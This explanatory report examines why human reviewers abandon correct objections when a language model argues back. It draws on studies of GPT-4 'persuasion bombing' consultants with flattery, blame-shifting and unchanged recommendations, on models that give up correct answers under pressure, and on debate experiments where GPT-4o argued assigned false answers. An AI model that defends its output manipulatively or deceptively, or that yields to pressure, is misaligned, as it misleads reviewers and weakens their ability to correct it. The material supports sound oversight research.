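# Why human reviewers back down when a model argues for its own output

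## What it means for a reviewer to back down

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write software, medical summaries, financial analyses and much else that must be checked, usually by a person, before anyone relies on it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, note that a human expert can carry legal and ethical responsibility, which an algorithm cannot, and that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight in high-stakes uses. Such oversight works only if the reviewer notices what is wrong and maintains the objection when the model responds. A reviewer can notice an error and still back down, as in this invented case.

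A model drafts a sales report for a retailer and describes an increase in revenue from 80 million euros to 100 million as a rise of 20 percent. The reviewer, an employee who has to approve the report before it goes to the board, replies that the figure should be 25 percent. The model apologises for the confusion, explains that it measured the change against current revenue because this gives a more cautious figure, adds a table of quarterly results, and concludes that 20 percent is the right number for the report. The reviewer finds nothing wrong with the table and approves the draft. The reviewer's correction was right, because a growth rate compares the change with the starting figure and 20 million is 25 percent of 80 million, but the reviewer gave it up.

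A *reviewer*, then, is a person whose task is to judge whether a model's output is acceptable. The message about 25 percent is an *objection*, a stated judgment that something in the output is wrong. The model's reply in defence of its output is *pushback*. This one has the ingredients that Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, lists in a summary of a study of consultants who used OpenAI's GPT-4: more data, an apology and an unchanged conclusion. A *concession* means dropping or weakening an objection after pushback, whether or not the objection was correct. If the reviewer had settled for a footnote about the method, that would count too. (Models also give way when users rebut them, as *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found, but that is the reverse case.)

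The wrong growth rate could also have reached the board because the reviewer missed it, as reviewers often do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a test of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts caught 44 percent of planted errors. They caught 55 percent when the planted rating was four points off and 29 percent when it was two points off. More time or a better checklist might help reviewers catch more errors, but neither would have helped the reviewer of the sales report, who had already found the error.

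A reviewer may also drop an objection because the model is right. Suppose the draft had correctly said 25 percent, and the reviewer had asked for 20 after dividing by the wrong year's revenue. If the model points out the mistake and the reviewer withdraws the objection, the review has worked. In a transcript, this exchange looks nearly the same as one in which the reviewer wrongly backs down, and only someone who knows the right figure can tell which is which. A raw count of concessions is therefore not enough to judge reviewers, so experimenters use questions with known answers or plant errors themselves.

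A count of reviewers' reversals has to separate two kinds. A *harmful reversal* changes a correct judgment to a wrong one, and a *beneficial reversal* changes a wrong judgment to a correct one. The names follow *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), which measured "harmful" and "beneficial" update rates among people judging claims about COVID-19.

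### When listening to the model helps

When a reviewer and a model disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. The reviewer's objection is either correct or mistaken, and the reviewer either keeps it or drops it, which gives four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names each one. "Over-reliance", for instance, means that a person abandons a correct answer for the AI system's wrong one. The paper excludes cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because they don't show whether the person relied on the system.

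Three quantities describe what happens in the disputed cases:

- *a* is the share of objections that are correct.
- *h* is the harmful reversal rate, the share of correct objections that the reviewer drops after pushback.
- *b* is the beneficial reversal rate, the share of mistaken objections that the reviewer drops after pushback.

The reviewer ends with the right judgment by keeping a correct objection or by dropping a mistaken one. Adding the two gives

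share of correct final judgments = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

Had the reviewer kept every objection, the share would simply have been *a*. Pushback therefore adds (1 − *a*)*b* and takes away *ah*. It lowers accuracy when *ah* is greater than (1 − *a*)*b*, which rearranges to

*a* > *b*/(*b* + *h*)

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer raises 100 objections, of which 70 are correct. After pushback, the reviewer drops 30 percent of the correct objections and 50 percent of the mistaken ones.

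| | Raised | Kept | Dropped | Correct final judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct objections | 70 | 49 | 21 | 49 |
| Mistaken objections | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| All objections | 100 | 64 | 36 | 64 |

If a reviewer's objections are correct 70 percent of the time, and the reviewer drops 30 percent of the correct objections and 50 percent of the incorrect ones, accuracy falls from 70 percent to 64. At these rates, the break-even point is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3), or 62.5 percent. Backing down lowers accuracy for reviewers who start above that point and raises it for those who start below. A reviewer whose objections are correct only half the time would end with 35 + 25 = 60 correct judgments out of 100, up from 50.

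The first reviewer dropped mistaken objections more readily than correct ones, but pushback still made the reviewer less accurate. Pushback helps only if *b*/*h* exceeds *a*/(1 − *a*), the odds that an objection is correct. A reviewer who is right in 70 percent of disputes must drop mistaken objections at more than 2.3 times the rate of correct ones, and one who is right in 90 percent must drop them at more than nine times the rate. A reviewer who drops correct and mistaken objections at the same rate gains from pushback only if most of the objections were mistaken.

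That last condition is less odd than it sounds, since *a* depends heavily on how often the model errs and is not the reviewer's overall accuracy. The experts in *EduPanel* disputed 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct outputs. Suppose reviewers with those rates check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error. They raise 44 correct objections and 90 mistaken ones, so *a* is about a third. Pushback would then raise accuracy as long as they dropped mistaken objections at more than about 0.49 times the rate of correct ones. A competent reviewer therefore has more to gain from hearing out a better model, at least if every wrong judgment does equal harm, which is often not the case. If letting an error through does ten times as much harm as rejecting sound work, each harmful reversal counts ten times, and these reviewers would need to drop mistaken objections at nearly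 five times the rate of correct ones.

The formula is a special case of one that Berger and colleagues published for people who receive advice from an AI system. Theirs also has a term for cases in which the person and the system agree at the outset. They applied it to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. Their results give a baseline for what people do when an AI system states its answer without arguing for it. People and system disagreed in about a third of cases. The system was right in 21 percent of all cases and the person in 13 percent, so the person was right in 38 percent of the disputed cases (*a*). People adopted the system's answer 34 percent of the time when it was correct (*b*) and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong (*h*). With these rates, the formula gives an accuracy of about 52 percent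 on the disputed cases, up from 38 percent.

So the people in these datasets changed their minds too seldom, as Berger and colleagues also conclude. This conclusion does not directly apply to a reviewer who faces pushback, because an argument can change both rates, and may change *h* more than *b*. In a study by Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent when a single AI adviser argued against their first answer.

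### How an audit works

Auditors were dealing with people who argue for their own work long before anyone reviewed AI output. An audit is an independent check of a company's accounts that investors and lenders rely on. The company's managers, called *client management*, prepare the accounts. The auditor tests them against records and other evidence to find misstatements, which are differences between what the accounts report and what the accounting rules require. A correction the auditor requests is called a *proposed adjustment*.

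*International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), issued by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, requires the auditor to tell management about every misstatement that is not clearly trivial and ask for its correction. If management refuses, the auditor must find out why, take the reasons into account, and decide whether the uncorrected misstatements are *material*, alone or together. Misstatements are material if they are large or important enough to affect the decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor also reports the uncorrected misstatements to those who oversee management, normally the board or its audit committee, and asks again for correction. The audit file must list all misstatements that were not clearly trivial and show which ones management corrected.

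Either management records a proposed adjustment, in full or in part, or the auditor lets it go and it is left out of the final accounts as a *waived adjustment*. Researchers can later use audit files to count how often auditors waive adjustments.

Suppose a company's customers owe it 50 million euros, and management expects 3 million of this never to be paid. The auditor's evidence supports a loss of between 5 and 6 million. *AS 2810*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, defines the misstatement as the difference between management's estimate and the nearest reasonable one. The auditor therefore proposes an adjustment of 2 million, which would lower pre-tax profit by the same amount. Management answers that the largest late payer has promised to settle in March. The promise may be good and the auditor's range too high, or the auditor may be tired of arguing.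 In either case, the file may show a waived adjustment of 2 million.

The FRC calls this a judgmental misstatement because it depends on whether management's estimate is reasonable. A factual misstatement is one about which there is no doubt, such as the wrong growth rate in the sales report. Judgmental misstatements leave more room for discussion. They also make it hard for an outsider to say afterwards whether the auditor's concession was a harmful or a beneficial reversal, since there may be no agreed right answer.

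Auditors routinely discuss adjustments with their clients. In *Evidence About Auditor–Client Management Negotiation Concerning Client’s Financial Reporting*, Gibbins, Salterio and Webb (2001) studied real negotiations chosen by 93 experienced audit partners, the senior auditors who lead the work. According to Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2007), in *Client Characteristics and the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors*, 67 percent of those partners negotiated with more than half of their clients, and all of them negotiated with some. Waiving an adjustment isn't always a defeat. Hatfield and colleagues describe a tactic in which the auditor raises inconsequential items with management and then openly waives them, so that management will be more willing to record the significant ones.

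### Why compare the two

Auditors and reviewers of AI output both have to check work by a party that often knows more about it than they do and that argues for it. Managers know the customers and contracts behind their estimates, while the auditor sees samples and documents. A model may draw on knowledge that its reviewer lacks, which is the problem Rahman and colleagues start from. Neither checker can solve this by refusing to listen, because some objections are mistaken and the other party's explanation is often the quickest way to find that out.

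Auditing researchers also separate noticing an error from standing by it. In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng cite DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality, still one of the two most used: the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. An auditor who discovers half of all breaches and reports 80 percent of those has reported 40 percent of the total. Better training in detection could raise the share of breaches discovered without changing the share of discovered breaches that are reported.

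Under the audit standard AS 2810, auditors should also corroborate management's explanations of significant unusual items, even when the explanations sound reasonable. The reviewer of the sales report had no such rule and accepted the model's account of its own method without corroboration. Auditors should also watch for selective correction, as when management accepts the adjustments that raise earnings and refuses those that lower them.

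*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of leading AI developers' safety and security practices, rather than of single outputs. Developers would have structured opportunities to correct factual errors, with safeguards against undue influence on the auditors' conclusions. A reviewer in conversation with a model similarly needs a way to accept corrections without giving in to pressure.

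Auditing differs from reviewing a model's output. A client's managers have their own interests in the accounts and, as Hatfield and colleagues report, a large say in whether the company keeps its audit firm, whereas a model cannot dismiss its reviewer. Auditors and managers often deal with each other year after year, under professional rules and with a risk of litigation. A reviewer may work alone through a long queue of outputs, and a model can produce another page of argument in seconds.

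## Management consultants who questioned GPT-4's advice

Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg, Lifshitz, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani, researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick, studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 on a business problem. They report in *GenAI as a Power Persuader* that when consultants challenged GPT-4's advice, it produced more arguments for the same advice instead of reconsidering it. The harder the consultants pressed, the more arguments it produced. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

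The consultants had to recommend one of a fictitious company's clothing brands for investment. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes what appears to be the same task in a companion study by an overlapping team. Participants received invented interview notes and business data on three brands, could use GPT-4 as they wished, and wrote a memo to the company's chief executive. Using GPT-4 for such work was risky. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an earlier experiment in which consultants who used AI to turn business data into a recommendation were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct solution. That experiment dates from 2023, but *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) notes that it was formally published only in March 2026.

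Accounts of the persuasion study disagree about its size. Walsh reports 72 consultants, as do Ferrazzi and Smith in *AI doesn’t just make mistakes. It defends them*. Stackpole (2026) reports 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, the same number as in the companion study. Probably 244 people did the task and 72 of them tried to validate GPT-4's output. Skills4Good AI, which sells courses on checking AI output, reports 132 validation attempts, an average of fewer than two for each of the 72.

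The total of 4,339 prompts that Walsh reports fits less well with a group of 72 people, since it would mean about 60 prompts each. In the companion study, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026) count nearly 5,000 interactions for all 244 consultants, or about 20 each. The 4,339 prompts therefore probably come from more than the 72 people, and attempts at validation made up about 3 percent of them. If this reading is right, about seven in ten consultants never tried to validate the output.

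### How GPT-4 replied

Consultants checked GPT-4's work by asking it to verify facts, pointing out inconsistencies, or telling it that they disagreed. Only the last two are objections, since a consultant who asks GPT-4 to check a growth figure has not yet said that the figure is wrong.

According to Walsh, the replies escalated in three stages. At first GPT-4 added statistics and other information that supported its original recommendation. If the consultant pressed on, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort and openness, but the recommendation stayed the same. If the questions continued, the replies used a wider mix of appeals, including claims about credibility, more logical argument and more attempts at rapport.

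The researchers identified 14 tactics and grouped them under Aristotle's three means of persuasion:

- **Credibility (ethos).** GPT-4 apologised for errors but presented them as minor, a move that client managers also make with auditors. It laid out its calculations conspicuously, or shifted the blame, as in "it seems you did not provide any financial data".
- **Logic (logos).** It compared the brands on figures that looked precise, and kept recasting the analysis so that it supported the first answer. A consultant who doubted the recommendation might receive a fresh table of comparisons.
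- **Emotion (pathos).** It echoed the consultants' wording, wrote of "we", and affirmed what they had said, as in "You are correct in your assessment".

Many of these tactics would also appear in a good answer. If a consultant had forgotten to paste in the financial data, GPT-4 was right to point this out. If its calculation was sound, it should have shown the calculation to anyone who asked. A label such as "appeal to logic" describes the form of a reply, not whether it is true. Downes (2026), a Canadian commentator on education, makes the related criticism that a model told to "validate" its answer responds much as people do when told the same. Downes adds that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's expert judgment.

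The order of the stages is harder to explain. Answering requests for support would not readily account for the model flattering a consultant who pressed a second time. The unchanged recommendation matters more, because a reviewer who asks for a check expects that it could confirm or overturn the recommendation.

### Whether the consultants gave in

The study shows what GPT-4 wrote, but it doesn't measure *h*, the rate at which reviewers drop correct objections. Experiments with judges and a single AI adviser have measured it. To get *h* from the 132 attempts, the researchers would have to find the ones where a consultant correctly objected, then count how often the consultant dropped the objection. If there were 50 such cases, the consultants might have given in 5 times or 40 times, and GPT-4's replies could have looked the same.

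Claims about the effect on people vary in strength. Randazzo told Walsh that the person ends up persuaded, or "simply beaten down enough", to accept the output. The claim is weaker in the summary of the team's own MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Validating LLM Output?*, which states that the volume of unrequested data and analysis "could" overwhelm users and lead them to override their expert judgment. Candelon and colleagues write that consultants who asked GPT-4 to check its own work were sometimes convinced by its confident defence of a wrong answer. This is direct testimony that harmful reversals happened, but it doesn't include how many consultants were affected.

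The companion study comes closer to an answer because its authors scored each memo on whether it recommended the correct brand. They also sorted the consultants by how they worked:

| Style | Share of consultants | Way of working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyborgs | 60% | Constant exchange with GPT-4, including challenges to its output | Persuasive memos, less accurate than the centaurs' |
| Centaurs | 14% | Own analysis, with GPT-4 for selected subtasks | Persuasive memos and the highest accuracy |
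| Self-automators | 27% | Handed nearly the whole task to GPT-4 | Less persuasive memos, less accurate than the centaurs' |

The cyborgs argued with GPT-4 but did worse than the centaurs, who mostly used it for reference. We would expect this if GPT-4 talked some cyborgs out of correct objections. But the consultants chose their own styles, so the centaurs may have been better analysts from the start. The centaurs also did the central analysis themselves, which would have helped them notice errors that the cyborgs missed. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44 percent of the self-automators accepted the output without any change, so they had no objection to drop.

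Downes also doubts that the task had a correct answer. The experimenters built the data themselves with one brand in mind, which partly answers this doubt, but the scoring doesn't establish who was right in each dispute along the way. A consultant could correctly object to a miscalculated growth rate even when GPT-4 was recommending the right brand. Another could ask for more weight on the interview notes, and no calculation could resolve that disagreement, which would resemble an auditor's judgmental misstatement. An estimate of *h* from these logs would have to exclude such cases or have independent experts rule on them.

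Downes's remaining point is that GPT-4 is a 2023 model, which limits how widely the result applies. The study shows how one model behaved on one task, so it cannot establish how the assistants of late 2026 respond to an objection, and other evidence points in the opposite direction.

### Models that give way

MIT Sloan's *Katherine C. Kellogg* quotes Kellogg as wanting people to see models as "interaction-sensitive persuaders" rather than over-agreeable followers. But many models are over-agreeable. For *Can we trust AI on climate information?*, published by UNESCO and University College London in November 2026, researchers disputed correct answers that 15 models had given to climate questions. According to Illingworth's *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (2026), all 15 gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. The UNESCO report names only two of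 the models and gives no results by model.

Illingworth then ran a similar test on three widely used assistants, in 27 conversations about three false claims on climate change. As in the UNESCO test, the pressure consisted of plain disagreement, pretended expertise and made-up evidence. None of the assistants changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by repeating that the claim was false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. The test is tiny, but it suggests that current products respond differently to pressure and that their response can depend on who the user claims to be.

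*Challenging the Evaluator* put multiple-choice questions to eight models and collected cases in which two models disagreed. It then showed one model the other's answer as though a user were objecting. About half of the objections were correct. When the objection came with a full argument, models accepted 66 percent of the correct ones and 45 percent of the mistaken ones. A bare assertion, "The answer should be C", persuaded them more often. Models then accepted 93 percent of the correct objections and 76 percent of the mistaken ones. The models differed widely. GPT-4.1 accepted 24 percent of mistaken objections that came with a full argument, and Llama 3.3 accepted 80 percent.

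In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), the user challenges the model's answer with only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and offers no alternative answer or reason. Lee tested four small open models and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. Qwen3-4B, which had answered 66 percent of the questions correctly, corrected 12 percent of its wrong answers when it had room for 96 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 43 percent when it had room for 1,024. The share of right answers it abandoned rose much less, from 8 to 14 percent. As a result, the challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points with short replies, a change within the margin of error, and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones.

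Lee's break-even rule for models has the same form as the one for human reviewers. But even with long replies, which raised its accuracy overall, Qwen3-4B dropped 11 percent of the right answers it had given a probability of at least 90 percent. An instruction not to change an answer without a reason made no measurable difference in a test with short replies.

### When a model defends its answer and when it gives way

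These results conflict less than they first seem to, because the studies recorded different things. In a multiple-choice test, the model can only keep or change one letter. A consultant's exchange with GPT-4 had many parts, so GPT-4 could concede one and defend the rest. For example, it could apologise for a miscalculated margin but call the error minor and recommend the same brand. A multiple-choice test on the margin alone would have recorded only the concession.

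Even in the simple case, an apology is a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B, another model in Lee's experiment, began 80 percent of its long replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", but it abandoned only 20 percent of its correct answers.

The form of the challenge matters too. Many consultants asked GPT-4 to clarify or justify its suggestions, which invites a defence. The simulated users in *Challenging the Evaluator* instead named a different answer, which gave the model something to agree with. Models adopted that answer 24 percent of the time when users formally asked them to assess it and gave no reasoning, but 85 percent of the time when users casually said "The answer should be C". Neither this experiment nor Lee's used open-ended business advice, so they can only suggest why GPT-4 defended its suggestions.

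A reviewer needs to know what the model's reply reveals about who is right. As before, let *a* be the share of objections that are correct. Let *u* be the rate at which the model accepts correct objections and *v* the rate at which it accepts mistaken ones. Then

share of accepted objections that are correct = *au*/(*au* + (1 − *a*)*v*)

If *u* and *v* are equal, this share is *a*, and the reviewer learns nothing from the model's agreement or refusal. Skills4Good AI says that GPT-4 escalated in all 132 validation attempts. If that is accurate, and GPT-4 defended right and wrong answers alike, its defence was no evidence of whether an answer was right.

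In the multiple-choice experiment, *u* was always higher than *v*, so the replies carried some information. The next table applies the formula to the average rates in *Challenging the Evaluator*, assuming exactly half of the objections are correct. The last row covers a test in which the model compared both answers side by side and no user objected.

| Form of the objection | Correct objections adopted | Mistaken objections adopted | If the model adopts it, chance that the objection is correct | If the model does not, chance that its first answer was correct |
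|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival answer only, formal wording | 32% | 16% | 66% | 55% |
| Rival answer with full reasoning | 66% | 45% | 60% | 62% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" | 65% | 43% | 60% | 62% |
| "The answer should be C" | 93% | 76% | 55% | 77% |
| Both answers side by side | 56% | 31% | 64% | 61% |

Most of these chances are between 55 and 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. If a reviewer insists that the answer is C and the model agrees, the reviewer has almost no new reason for confidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, where the reviewer's objections are correct only a third of the time, the model's agreement would raise the chance that the reviewer is right from 33 to 38 percent.

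A model's refusal to change its answer after a flat assertion is more informative. The model's first answer had been correct in 77 percent of such cases, so a reviewer should recheck the objection if a model that usually gives in stands firm. But the models resisted this wording only about one time in six, and the reviewer would need to know how often the model usually gives in to interpret the refusal. The same firm reply from GPT-4 in the consultants' chats would have been much weaker evidence that its answer was correct.

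### Checking outside the chat

Randazzo and colleagues advise people to check facts outside the conversation with the model. Skills4Good AI illustrates this with an invented litigator who doubts that a court case supports the model's conclusion. The model answers with three more authorities and a commentary. The litigator reads the decision itself and finds that it covers only consumer contracts, so it doesn't apply to the dispute, which is about a commercial contract. Some of the real consultants worked in a similar way. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, so the result did not depend on GPT-4's account of its own work.

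The researchers also recommend asking the model for neutral, academic replies and having separate models criticise its output. Ferrazzi and Smith quote the researchers' call for "parallel agents or complementary mechanisms of oversight". The study of the consultants did not test any of this advice.

*Challenging the Evaluator* gives some indirect support for moving the check to a new session. Models did best when they compared the two answers side by side. When half of the objections were correct, the models' final verdicts were right in about 62 percent of disputes, compared with 61 percent after an objection with full reasoning and 59 percent after "The answer should be C". The gain is small, and it concerns the models' accuracy, not whether reviewers keep more of their correct objections when they leave the chat.

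Ferrazzi and Smith suggest that companies watch for replies that grow longer or more confident after a challenge. Growing confidence may be worth recording, but Lee's results are a reason for caution about length. The models in that experiment corrected more of their errors when they could write more, so limiting reply length could suppress corrections as well as persuasion. Reviewers can also judge a long reply more easily if they can check part of it against an outside source.

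Outside sources help most with factual objections. A reviewer can recompute a growth rate in a minute or read a court decision in an hour. A spreadsheet can't show how much weight a brand's interview notes deserve, so on such questions a reviewer who leaves the chat still needs to consult another informed person, preferably one who has not read the model's defence.

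## Judges who faced one AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer

Rahman and colleagues measured how often people abandon a correct judgment when a model argues against it, which the study of the consultants had left open. They asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Each judge recorded an answer, questioned a model that argued for a randomly assigned answer, and then answered again. The researchers knew which claims were true, so they could count how often judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and from a wrong answer to a right one.

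In a *single-adviser protocol*, which research papers call "consultancy", one model argues for an assigned answer and a human judge questions it. Researchers use it to test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. One difference is that the judge commits to a verdict before the model has written anything, while a reviewer objects to existing output. But when the adviser argues against the judge's first answer, the judge must decide whether to keep or drop a stated judgment, as a reviewer must after pushback.

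### How a session worked

The researchers surveyed 650 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. The researchers kept claims that a non-expert could believe either way, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

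A judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-4o then presented its opening case, answered the judge's questions in a second round, and gave its final evidence in a third. The judge had to write a response of at least 50 characters each time. At the end, the judge gave a new verdict and confidence rating and explained the decision. Each session took about 11 minutes. The judges completed 448 usable sessions, between six and seven each.

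GPT-4o could cite web sources from a pool that included reliable pages and misinformation. The judges could not read these sources themselves and had to rely on the model's account of them. GPT-4o's instructions stressed not conceding and included the line "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

One claim was that observational studies had found no effect of eye protection on the spread of COVID-19. A judge thought this was true, with a confidence of 20. GPT-4o, assigned to argue correctly that the claim was false, cited a review in *The Lancet* that linked eye protection to a fall in infection risk from 16 to 5.5 percent. The judge asked what an observational study was and how the review had gathered its data, then wrote "You sure convinced me" and switched to "false" with a confidence of 90. The judge was right to switch, but neither question would have exposed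 a misquoted figure.

Sharper questions don't always help either. Rahman and colleagues also ran sessions with AI judges, and in one of them GPT-4o had to argue the false claim that an early vaccine had produced little increase in neutralising antibodies. It cited antibody levels of 1.9 to 4.6 times those of recovered patients and called the increase modest. The AI judge asked for figures from other vaccines to support that description. GPT-4o cited a vaccine with 3.8 times the level of recovered patients and called this a stronger response. The AI judge accepted the false claim, even though 3.8 is within the range GPT-4o had just called modest.

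### How often the human judges changed their answers

The human judges' results depend on whether the first answer was right and which side GPT-4o took:

| Judge's first answer | Answer GPT-4o argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

GPT-4o opposed the judge in the first two rows. Judges distinguished between good and bad arguments to some extent, since those who had been wrong dropped their answer 74.7 percent of the time, but those who had been right still dropped theirs 50.7 percent of the time.

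Opposition did not cause all of these reversals. Judges dropped a correct answer 10.4 percent of the time even when GPT-4o argued for it, perhaps because its case was unconvincing or they answered carelessly. They also dropped a wrong answer 18.9 percent of the time when GPT-4o supported it. Compared with these sessions, opposition added about 40 percentage points to the rate of harmful reversals and about 56 to the rate of beneficial ones.

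The accuracy formula from the start of the report shows the combined effect. The judges had been right in 140 of the 223 sessions in which GPT-4o opposed them, so *a* is 0.628. With *h* = 0.507 and *b* = 0.747,

0.628 × (1 − 0.507) + 0.372 × 0.747 ≈ 0.31 + 0.28 ≈ 0.587

Accuracy therefore fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent. The break-even point is

0.747/(0.747 + 0.507) ≈ 0.596

so at these rates pushback lowers accuracy once more than about 60 percent of objections are correct. The judges were just above that point.

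Accuracy fell only slightly. Judges changed 71 answers from right to wrong and 62 from wrong to right, a net loss of nine correct answers. If each of the 133 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a gap of at least nine would occur more than 40 percent of the time. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that people drop many correct judgments than that pushback makes them less accurate overall.

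The averages also hide a difference between the two groups of judges:

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers dropped (*h*) | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Wrong answers dropped (*b*) | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Break-even point | 56% | 65% |
| Accuracy before | 65.5% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy after | 52.6% | 65.4% |

Mainstream judges started above their break-even point and became less accurate, while sceptics started below theirs and became more accurate. Both groups corrected wrong answers at similar rates, but mainstream judges gave up right answers more often, which accounts for most of the difference. They may have done so because they were readier to trust a reply full of citations, but the researchers did not test this. A regression that allowed for repeated sessions by the same person showed no significant difference between the groups in how much the protocol affected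 their accuracy.

### Compared with advice that comes without an argument

In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, where the AI system gave no argument, people dropped 34 percent of their wrong answers and 20 percent of their right ones. The COVID-19 judges, who heard arguments, dropped 75 and 51 percent. Both rates were more than twice as high, but the judges were no more selective, since the ratio between the rates was about 1.5, compared with 1.7 without arguments. The tasks and participants differed too much to isolate the effect of arguing, but the results fit the idea that an argument makes people more willing to drop both wrong and right answers.

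Advice raised accuracy in those datasets, while the COVID-19 judges became less accurate. The results differed mostly because the COVID-19 judges started out right in 63 percent of disputes, compared with 38 percent in the datasets. If people who started at 38 percent changed their answers at the same rates as the COVID-19 judges, they would end at 65 percent.

At the same rates, a reviewer whose objections are correct 90 percent of the time would end at 52 percent accuracy. Such a reviewer would probably drop fewer correct objections than these judges did, so 52 percent is not a forecast. But even if the reviewer still dropped three quarters of the mistaken objections, pushback would lower accuracy if the reviewer also dropped more than about one in twelve of the correct ones.

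### Confidence before and after the exchange

Judges who were surer of a correct first answer kept it more often. Judges dropped 40.7 percent of correct answers when their initial confidence was low (40 or less), 35.6 percent when it was moderate, and still 26.7 percent when it was strong (70 or more). These rates are all below 50.7 percent because they also include sessions in which GPT-4o agreed with the judge. But confident judges also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, dropping 41.9 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent for judges with low confidence.

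Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the exchange, confidence rose by 20 points on average. Some had heard GPT-4o argue for the wrong answer they already held, while others had rejected its argument for the correct answer and could still become more confident. A reviewer's greater certainty after a long exchange with a model is therefore not evidence that the reviewer is right.

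Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure how well the judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. A judge who says 90 percent scores 0.01 on that answer if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The judges' average score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after they talked to the single adviser. They would have scored 0.25 by reporting 50 percent confidence in every answer.

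### The same task with two opposing models

The researchers also tested debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers about each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. The debates also produced 448 sessions. The figures below cover all sessions in both formats, including those in which the single adviser agreed with the judge. The reversal rates follow from the accuracy figures and the share of judges who changed their answer.

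| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 61.4% | 63.2% |
| Accuracy after | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Correct first answers dropped | 31% | 15% |
| Wrong first answers dropped | 46% | 45% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing a single adviser. They corrected their mistakes about equally often in both formats, so nearly all the gain came from switching from a right answer to a wrong one half as often in debate. Hearing an opponent did not simply make judges more stubborn, since they would then have corrected fewer mistakes too.

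Debate protected correct answers at every level of initial confidence. With debate, judges dropped 11.8 percent of correct answers given with low confidence, 20.2 percent of those given with moderate confidence and 13.1 percent of those given with strong confidence. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231.

However, some of debate's ten-point advantage may come from practice and from how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 judges first completed the single-adviser sessions. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The chosen judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates began, so better knowledge of COVID-19 explains little of the gap. But they had practised by then, and people who weigh arguments carefully may be harder to mislead in any format. In the published version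 of the study, to which Rahman and colleagues added claims about climate change, the advantage of debate was 4 to 10 percent across the two topics.

### Where the protocol came from

The single-adviser protocol began as a comparison for debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, on the theory that defending a lie is harder than exposing one. To test whether the opponent helps, researchers needed a version without one, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered questions about texts from a reading-comprehension test, with help from people or models arguing for an answer.

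When humans argued, judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing a single adviser. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 percent of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews the experiment and notes that many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. When AI models argued, judges were right 78 percent of the time after a debate and 80 percent after hearing a single adviser, not a significant difference. The 2023 models argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges saw through them more easily than through dishonest humans.

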